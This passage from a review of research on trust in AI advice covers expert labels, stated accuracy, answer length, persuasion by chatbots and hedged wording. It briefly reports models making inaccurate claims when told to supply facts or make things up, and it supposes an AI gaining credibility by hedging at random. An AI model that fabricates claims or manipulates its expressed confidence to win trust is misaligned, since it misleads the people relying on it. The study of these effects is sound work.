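where b is agreement when the label names a human and claims no expertise. Agreement is then b + e for a human expert and b + a + e + i for an expert AI. Subtracting the first from the second leaves a + i. The effect of expertise, e, cancels because both labels claim it. The comparison would give the same answer whether expertise was worth nothing or 20 points.

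This problem affects the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, which compared an "expert AI model" with a human policy expert. Their unlabelled group does not solve it, because a penalty for AI and a bonus for expertise could have cancelled out. The study by Reis and colleagues has a different problem. It compared a doctor with a chatbot that had no stated qualifications, so it cannot separate a dislike of AI from respect for a medical licence.

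To measure what an AI system gains from being called an expert, an experiment has to compare the labels "expert AI" and "AI". The difference between them is e + i. Few experiments seem to have done this with identical answers. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) comes closest. In July 2025, 1,502 Americans judged advice about cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing. The advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

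Across the cholesterol and chest-pain scenarios, people rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 out of 5 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The two AI systems did not differ significantly (p = .68). The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about −0.21 to 0.05 for the AI nurse's rating minus ChatGPT's, so any advantage for the AI nurse was small compared with the human nurse's lead. People rated whether the patient should take the advice at 3.20 out of 4 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Both outcomes are stated judgements about a fictional patient.

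The specialist label could still have had an effect that this comparison hid. ChatGPT is a familiar name, while nobody had heard of the AI nurse, and familiarity may have made up for the lack of medical training. Landrum and colleagues raise this possibility. A cleaner test would describe the same unfamiliar chatbot as either a general assistant or a medical specialist.

In an exploratory analysis, people who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but there was no such relationship for ChatGPT. If this result replicates, medical branding on a chatbot would appeal most to people who have less trust in doctors.

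### Accuracy figures as a claim of expertise

A developer can also advertise a system's expertise by stating how often it is right. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some received no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data.

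Every group saw the same predictions, and the stated accuracies were all true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies and chosen cases on which all four agreed. They measured how much people said they trusted the model and how often people changed their answers to match it. The stated accuracy significantly affected both. Paying a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference, although that is a small incentive.

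In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had people detect deception with a machine's help. People trusted the machine's predictions more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy, although 50% is no better than chance when choosing between two answers. This increase in trust almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency. The percentage alone seems to have worked much like a placebic reason, and the explanation helped people see how uninformative the figure was.

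### What changes once people see the results

Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, people learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy still affected them, but less than before.

A simple model shows why some effect would remain. Suppose that someone gives the stated accuracy as much weight as k observed cases. After n cases, their estimate of the model's accuracy is

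(k × stated accuracy + n × observed accuracy) / (k + n)

Suppose k is 20 and two people both see 80% on 20 cases. The one who first read "60%" would estimate 70%, and the one who first read "95%" would estimate 87.5%. The gap between them would halve from 35 points to 17.5, and after 100 cases it would be about 6 points.

People did not always combine the figures this way. The stated accuracy still mattered when the observed accuracy was 100%, but had at most a very small effect when the observed accuracy was 55%. The formula predicts that it would make the same difference in both cases. People may have seen little reason to follow a model that was right 55% of the time, whatever accuracy its developer had stated. They may also have stopped believing the stated figure. An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues is consistent with this second explanation, since people generally trusted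 the model more after learning that it had done better than they had, but not if it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, varied stated and observed accuracy in a similar task and again found that both affected whether people followed the model. Once people had seen results, the observed accuracy generally had the larger effect. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may have been overreacting, because they had seen results from only a few cases.

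A system's record affects how persuasive it is only if people are told how it did. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot that had argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them to change their answers 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's record made no difference.

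These conversations show how hard it is to judge an adviser on questions one cannot answer alone, although their content was not fixed and no label described the chatbot's expertise. In a preliminary test, students averaged 47% on these two-option questions, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against. Patients who ask an "AI nurse" about cholesterol are in a similar position. They may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, so experience would do little in the meantime to correct any trust the label had created.

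## The length of an answer

A reader who cannot check an answer may judge it by its length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people could learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong arguments they meet tend to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones. Language models may weaken the link between length and strength, because they can write four paragraphs in support of a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

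Researchers have found it hard to test whether length persuades by itself, since longer texts usually say more.

### Counting arguments

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo published an experiment that varied the number of arguments in a message. As in their work on expertise, the message proposed that students should have to pass an exam before graduating. It gave three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, and the exam would start either the next year or in ten years. A Japanese summary, *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (roughly, "Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments"), describes the results. When the exam was ten years away, people's attitudes depended on the number of arguments and not on their quality. When it was a year away, readers were more involved and quality mattered, but number had no overall effect because extra arguments helped a strong case and hurt a weak one.

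This experiment did not hold content fixed, because the six added arguments gave readers six more reasons. Readers who weighed those arguments should have found six strong ones much more convincing than six weak ones, and the more involved readers apparently did. The less involved readers seem to have noticed mainly that there were many arguments.

The result for involved readers is not very surprising, given how Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) explains that they called a message strong if people who were told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. People who thought about these messages would therefore be expected to prefer the strong ones. But the definition does not guarantee that less involved readers will be swayed by the number of arguments.

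### The same arguments at two lengths

Wood and colleagues kept the number of arguments at three and varied their length. They gave 120 psychology students a transcript in which a biology graduate student argued against preserving the environment. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80. Although the long versions had more detail, the researchers wrote both to present essentially the same information, and readers in a pretest rated them as similarly strong and easy to understand.

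One or two weeks earlier, the students had listed what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done to preserve it. Wood and colleagues expected length to matter most to students who could list little, because they had less knowledge to test the arguments against. The table shows average opinions after reading, on a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement with the speaker. The averages combine strong and weak arguments and adjust for earlier opinions.

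| Facts and experiences listed | Long arguments | Short arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

Length made a statistically significant difference only to the students who had listed the least. But this group had just 39 people, and the evidence that length affected them more than the others is weak. The published test statistics imply that the effect was about 1.4 points larger for them than for the students who had listed the most, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 3.0.

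The longer arguments were more persuasive to the students who had listed the least, though these students gave the speaker almost the same rating for expertise at both lengths (9.5 and 9.6 out of 15). Students as a whole rated him as more expert when his arguments were long, but most of this increase came from those who had listed the most, whose opinions barely moved. Length therefore does not seem to have worked by making the speaker seem knowledgeable. The students who had listed the least may have used length as a sign of a good case without forming any view of the speaker. They may also have learned something from the extra detail, which would have been newer to them than to the other students.

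### Longer explanations from AI systems

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, varied the length of explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2. Newer models have since replaced all three. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of the paper in January 2025 as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

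GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, such as high-school physics and world history, and got 55% and 50% right. GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions and got 63% right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, measured by the probability each model gave to its chosen answer.

In the main experiment, 179 people estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Each answer came with one of nine explanations, which combined three levels of expressed confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The long explanations were a paragraph, the short ones used as few words as possible, and the shortest were just a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

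People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and relied on simple cues such as length.

That conclusion needs some qualification because the bare statement contains no explanation, so comparing it with the other versions tests the effect of having an explanation as well as the effect of its length. An early draft of the paper, with 40 people per model, compared only the short and long explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations were more than three times the length of its short ones, but this made no clear difference to people's confidence. PaLM 2's longer explanations did raise confidence when the answer was worded as unsure. Much of the effect in the final paper may therefore come from adding a short explanation to the bare statement.

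The content also varied with length, since the models wrote a new explanation for each version. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation included the false claim that velocity is "conserved in collisions". Its long, confident explanation correctly used the conservation of momentum and ruled out two of the other options. The short explanation that expressed doubt ended with a different answer. Anyone who knew some physics had good reason to trust the long version more. Still, if longer explanations had usually contained such useful differences and people had noticed them, people should have become better at spotting wrong answers.

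### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The same experiment also varied how sure the model said it was. According to the early draft, people on average put the chance that GPT-3.5 was right at 77% when they read its ordinary explanations and at 52% when the explanation said it was not sure. The figures for PaLM 2 were 75% and 48%. The ordinary explanations led people to overestimate both models by more than 20 points.

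Less confident wording reduces this overestimate. But as in the invented example earlier, hedging helps people reject errors only if answers that are more likely to be wrong are hedged more. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by matching the wording to the probability the model gave to its answer. They measured people's sensitivity as the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

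| Model | Model's own probabilities | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of this. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes this as a disconnect between what the models know and what people think they know. Matching the wording of explanations to the models' probabilities closed about a third of the gap for PaLM 2, half for GPT-4o and two thirds for GPT-3.5.

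The researchers took the judgements from the main experiment and kept only those in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, so nobody in the study used a system that matched its wording in this way. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the score for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than 0.59.

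Another experiment, with 81 people, came closer to holding the content fixed. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure instead of composing new ones. In the published example, the unsure version repeats the original explanation almost word for word. Wording that matched the model's confidence again helped, with scores of 0.68 and 0.69, so people can benefit from an honest "I'm not sure" even if the model gives no new reasons for doubt.

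Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why ordinary explanations sound so sure. People may prefer detailed explanations, and developers train models on people's preferences. Or, once a model has stated an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer, which tends to be an assertive case for it. If either guess is right, a long explanation from such a model is poor evidence that its answer is correct.

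### More words usually mean more claims

In political conversations with AI, the number of factual claims correlates closely with how much people change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasive strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

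Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions.

However, the researchers randomised the models' instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to supply facts may also write more words or sound more authoritative, and either could persuade people. Another result suggests that something besides the number of claims matters. The researchers had some models generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a reward model to choose the most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.

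A simple model shows why length and claims are so hard to separate. Suppose that

support = α + a × words + b × claims

where *a* is the effect of an extra word and *b* the effect of an extra claim. If every message makes *k* claims per word, then claims = *k* × words, and

support = α + (a + b*k*) × words

Researchers can then estimate only the sum a + bk. Length could account for the whole effect, or claims could, and both explanations would fit the data equally well. To separate them, researchers need to randomly assign messages that make claims at different rates.

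The distinction matters because claims are part of an argument's content, so someone who changes her mind after hearing ten relevant facts instead of three has responded to reasons. But she may not be able to tell which of the ten are true. The strategy of supplying facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that strategy, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims were more persuasive than true ones. When they told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

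### An AI limited to human length and speed

A later set of experiments deliberately changed the length of an AI's messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. People chatted by text about one of ten UK policies without being told whether their partner was human. The AI systems were more persuasive than the humans, even after 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours studying their past conversations and practising against the AI.

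The researchers suspected that the AI won because it could write so much so quickly, so they added a version that wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and took about as long to reply. The word and claim totals in the table are approximate. The word totals are the average message length multiplied by the average number of turns, and the debaters' claim totals are calculated from the reported increase after coaching.

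| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds to reply | Under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Words per conversation | 1,900 | 350 | 280 |
| Claims per conversation | 37 | 12 | 5 |
| Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI | – | −4.2 points | −4.1 points |

The restriction removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This is good evidence that the lead depended on producing long messages quickly. The restricted AI still had about 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect, with less than a fifth of the words.

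The comparison does not isolate length, because the restricted AI also replied more slowly and made a third as many claims. A wait of a minute and a half gives people time to think of objections. It may also make their partner seem more human, and people rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale. Testing two more versions, one with long messages at human speed and one with short messages at full speed, would separate the effect of length from the effect of delay, but not from the effect of the number of claims.

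Hackenburg and colleagues favour the number of claims as the explanation. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across the 13 groups they compared. When they analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. The restriction also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their enjoyment by only about 6.

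The debaters' results fit this explanation less well. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. An increase from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If persuasion rises by the same amount each time the number of claims doubles, an increase from 5 to 12 should have added more than 3 points, which is well outside the interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The debaters may have made up the difference in other ways, perhaps by choosing better arguments or building more rapport. But the two groups also had conversations of similar length and wrote at similar speeds, so length or speed could explain why they were equally persuasive.

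Even if claims explain the AI's lead, it is unclear how they persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little support, that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or that people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Petty and Cacioppo's less involved readers seem to have done the last of these.

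In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. If the AI's extra persuasion had come from people being impressed by the amount of text, both theories described earlier predict that it would have faded faster than opinions based on the arguments. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5% of theirs. This is some evidence against the idea that length worked only as a cue, although the humans' remaining effect was too small to measure well.

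### What a clean test would need

An experiment that separated the effect of length from the effect of claims would need at least five versions of each answer. The word and claim counts here are only illustrative.

| Version | Words | Claims | Relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Padded without new claims | 250 | 4 | 4 |
| Padded with true but irrelevant claims | 250 | 10 | 4 |
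| Full | 250 | 10 | 10 |
| Full but condensed | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of extra words when the claims stay the same. Comparing the two full versions gives a second estimate of that effect, for an answer with many claims. If people also find the answer with irrelevant claims more convincing than the one padded without added claims, they are probably responding to the number of facts without asking whether those facts support the conclusion. If people weigh what they read, they should find the full version more convincing than the irrelevant one.

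Suppose the question is whether one country has more people than another. The version with irrelevant facts might add the date of each country's constitution and the length of its coastline. These facts are true and easy to check, but a careful reader would give them no weight. She might even trust the answer less, because including them suggests that the author doesn't understand the question.

The version padded without new claims is the hardest to write. When independent readers list the claims in the short and padded versions, as described earlier, their lists should match. Even if they do, the padded version's repetition could irritate people. The condensed version, with ten claims in 100 words, may be tiring to read, so it would help to measure how difficult people found each version.

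Half of the answers should be wrong, to show whether padding affects people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) or only their overall tendency to accept answers (bias). The wrong answers should be padded in the same way as the right ones, without adding new errors.

By the earlier calculation, a study with five versions would need about 3,500 people to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations if each person judged one answer. It would also need dozens of different answers.

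Some experiments come close to parts of this design. Wood and colleagues compared full arguments at two lengths, but on only one topic. Steyvers and colleagues cite research by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative, even when the information was the same. That result is closer to a pure effect of length than anything in the AI persuasion studies above, but it concerns people's opinions of a review, and someone can find a long review more informative without being more inclined to accept its verdict on the paper.

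## Expressed confidence

"The capital of Kiribati is Tarawa" and "I think the capital of Kiribati is Tarawa" give the same answer but make different claims. The second reports what the speaker thinks, so it could be true even if the capital were somewhere else. Experiments on expressed confidence can therefore hold the answer fixed more easily than they can hold all of the content fixed. People who trust a hedged answer less may be responding to information in the hedge.

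### How changing the confidence can change the claim

| Way of varying confidence | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it's Tarawa" | Admits a limit in the speaker's knowledge |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's unclear, but it seems to be Tarawa" | Implies that the evidence is weak or mixed |
| Strong marker | "I'm certain it's Tarawa" | Implies that the speaker has good grounds |
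| Numerical certainty | "Tarawa (70% certain)" | Adds a forecast that people can check against a record |
| Authoritative tone | Flat statements in technical language | Makes the text more formal and perhaps harder to read |

Authoritative tone is the hardest of these to isolate because it has no single defining feature. The other four are easier to add to an answer, but adding them can still change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to write the same answer in 50 ways, from high confidence down to "complete uncertainty, reject to reply". The prompt also requires all 50 sentences to convey the same core answer, which a sentence that declines to reply can't do. In the prompt's example, that answer is that Ken Noda was 20 when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House.

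Small changes in wording can accompany large differences in reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". The weakest phrases nearly all combine an admission of doubt with "maybe", so it is unclear which of the two lowered reliance. "I'm fairly sure it's" scored 68%, 16 points more than "I'm pretty sure it's", although the two mean much the same. That gap could easily be chance, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

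### "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person and impersonal hedges. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers presented as coming from an imaginary search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong. One of the three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge instead of a plain "Yes" or "No", and the rest of the answer stayed the same.

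| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Some impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The agreement figure for the last group, people without the AI, is how often they reached the AI's answer by themselves. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and improved accuracy, but not significantly. People without the AI were the most accurate, probably because 93% of them said they had searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

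Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect. The direct comparison supports this less than the table suggests, because the two hedged groups differed significantly only in their wish to use the system. Comparisons of hedged and unhedged answers within each group suggest the opposite. An impersonal hedge lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant.

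Hearing "I'm not sure" a few times may make people warier of everything the system tells them, which would reconcile these results. People in the first-person group correctly rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. If hedges do make people warier overall, comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the group understates the hedges' effect. People also seem to have interpreted the two wordings differently. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

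The researchers assigned hedges at random, so a hedge was equally likely to appear on a right or a wrong answer. The next table shows, based on their estimates, whether hedges still helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
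| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Neither hedge clearly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The hedges mainly made people less willing to accept any answer, which helped because this search engine was wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, an impersonal hedge would have lowered their accuracy from about 92% to 81%. A good system would need wording matched to its confidence in each answer, like the wording Steyvers and colleagues tested.

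### Overreliance in four languages

The same hedge may also influence readers less in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often models were wrong when they sounded certain and how often people relied on certain-sounding answers.

For the first part, researchers gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The models were GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. The prompts included examples with phrases such as "I think", since models rarely express confidence unless asked to. People then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated Llama's.

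The second part used people who spoke English and one of French, German or Japanese at an advanced level, with 45 people for each pair of languages. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the order of the languages chosen at random. The start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", appeared under each question, and people chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because each person was tested in both languages, a difference between, say, Japanese and English can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting in general.

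Rathi and colleagues define *overreliance risk* as

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, people relied on 66.34% of strongly worded answers, and 11.26% of all strongly worded answers were wrong, so the risk is 0.6634 × 0.1126 = 0.0747, or 7.47%. In Japanese, the risk is 0.7891 × 0.1485 = 0.1172, or 11.72%.

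| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The risk of relying on a strongly worded GPT-4o answer that is wrong is 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. People relied on strongly worded answers 1.19 times as often in Japanese, and those answers were wrong 1.32 times as often, so the model's errors account for more of the gap than people's reliance does.

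People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, and the same was true of moderately and strongly worded answers. Japanese speakers are therefore not necessarily better protected, even though 59% of the confidence phrases GPT-4o used in Japanese were weak. Their greater reliance on hedged answers may be reasonable, because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, which makes a Japanese hedge weaker evidence of doubt than an English one.

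The formula leaves out how often a model uses strong wording. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's phrases were strong, so strongly worded errors that people would rely on make up 0.42 × 7.47% = 3.1% of its answers. In Japanese, at most 41% were strong, and such errors make up more than 3.1% of answers only if the actual share of strong phrases was above 27%. A full comparison would also count the errors that people accept despite a hedge.

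Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. Participants in this experiment couldn't tell the two apart, because they saw only the opening phrase of each reply and never the answer. This isolates the effect of the phrase, but it probably also exaggerates how much such phrases matter in ordinary use, where someone who asks about Kiribati and reads "I'm certain it's Paris" can see that the answer is wrong.

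Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on answers with no confidence phrase even more than on ones that express strong confidence. Perhaps "I'm certain" reminds people that doubt is possible. An operator who wanted to increase reliance might therefore do better to remove every expression of confidence than to add strong ones.

### Certainty as a percentage

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed people a percentage instead of a phrase. They asked 208 people to judge eight claims that an AI system had labelled true or false. Next to each label was the system's certainty, and people could open two documents with the evidence behind it. They then chose either to use the system's verdict or to do more research. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the same study in a doctoral thesis.)

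People used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the stated certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below. They were also slightly but significantly more confident in their own decisions when the certainty was high, by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

The system calculated its certainty separately for each claim, so the high and low percentages seem to have been shown with different claims. A model may well be less certain when the evidence conflicts, and conflicting evidence would make a careful reader less sure even without seeing a percentage. With only four claims at each level, other differences between the claims could also have affected the result, so the comparison probably did not isolate the effect of the percentage.

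A low percentage can also change the claim more than a hedge does. For example, the system labelled a claim about windmills "False" with 31% certainty. Someone who took this as a 31% chance that the label was right, and assumed "true" was the only alternative, would conclude that the claim was probably true. But the figure came from how the model spread its probability over three labels, including one for not enough information, which people were unlikely to guess. Warren and colleagues' participants reported using the certainty figure in 31% of their decisions and the evidence in 68%.

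### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists studied expressed confidence in human advisers long before they studied it in AI. The *confidence heuristic* is the rule that a more confident adviser probably knows more. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that stocks rose about as often as the adviser's estimates implied, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last two the advisers' confidence influenced how knowledgeable they seemed. Stone said in a Wake Forest University announcement that people think a more confident adviser has made more correct judgements "even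 when that is not the case".

An invented example shows what this preference can cost. Suppose two advisers each predict the right direction for 75% of stocks. One always claims to be 75% sure and the other 95% sure. A common measure of error squares the gap between the stated chance and what happened (1 if the prediction was right, 0 if it was wrong) and averages the results:

- calibrated adviser: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.188
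- overconfident adviser: 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.228

The overconfident adviser is worse by this measure, though both advisers are right equally often. A client who bet heavily whenever the overconfident adviser claimed to be 95% sure would lose those bets five times as often as expected.

Not everyone follows the heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers can also seem more expert by varying their confidence across several predictions, even if this lowers their average confidence. This inference is reasonable because experts find some questions harder than others, but it could also let an AI system gain credibility by hedging at random.

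Confidence can be a diagnostic cue, meaning that it occurs more often with true or good advice. Whether an eyewitness's confidence is diagnostic depends on how the police conduct the identification test. Wixted and Wells (2017) note that mistaken identifications contributed to over 70% of 349 wrongful convictions in the United States that DNA evidence later overturned. But they conclude that a witness's first identification is usually accurate if the witness makes it with high confidence under proper conditions.

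The figures from Rathi and colleagues allow a similar check on AI. GPT-4o answered 81% of the English questions correctly overall, and 89% of those on which it used strong wording. For the larger Llama model, the figures were 67% and 64%. Strong wording such as "I'm certain" was therefore useful evidence that GPT-4o was right, but not that the Llama model was. A user could not have told from a single answer whether a model's strong wording was a sign of accuracy.

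### Confident witnesses who turn out to be wrong

People can revise their trust once they see that someone's confidence was unfounded. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this in two experiments. According to The Psychologist, people compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

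Both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake, so people who cared only about accuracy should have lowered their trust in both equally. But the error showed that the confident witness could be sure and wrong, which made her certainty about the accident less informative. The unconfident witness had been right to doubt herself, so if she was sure of something else, her certainty was still informative.

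In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed, and the researchers conclude that credibility depends on whether the witnesses "were justified in believing what they believed". A justified belief can still be wrong. Pozzi and Mazzarella imagine a witness who has good grounds for confidently identifying a car passenger but is mistaken. Distrusting that witness as much as one who had guessed would be harsh.

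These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, whose students preferred the adviser with the worse calibration. The difficulty of the task could explain the difference. A witness's confident mistake about one simple fact is easy to notice, but to notice that a financial adviser is overconfident, a student would have to compare many stated chances with many outcomes. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* also suggests that such checks take some skill. In its four experiments, adults discredited people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Children aged five and six did not, although they did use confidence and accuracy separately.

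The witness experiments are evidence that adults treat confidence as a claim about reliability and withdraw their trust when that claim turns out to be false. This protects them only if they find out it was false, as some of the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues did.

### From answers to attitudes

There is much less evidence on whether confident wording changes people's attitudes. The AI experiments above measured what people did with right or wrong answers. The AI persuasion experiments by Gallegos, Boissin, Rauchfleisch, Hackenburg and their colleagues measured opinions, but varied things such as labels, strategies and message length. None of them randomised how sure the AI sounded while keeping its arguments the same.

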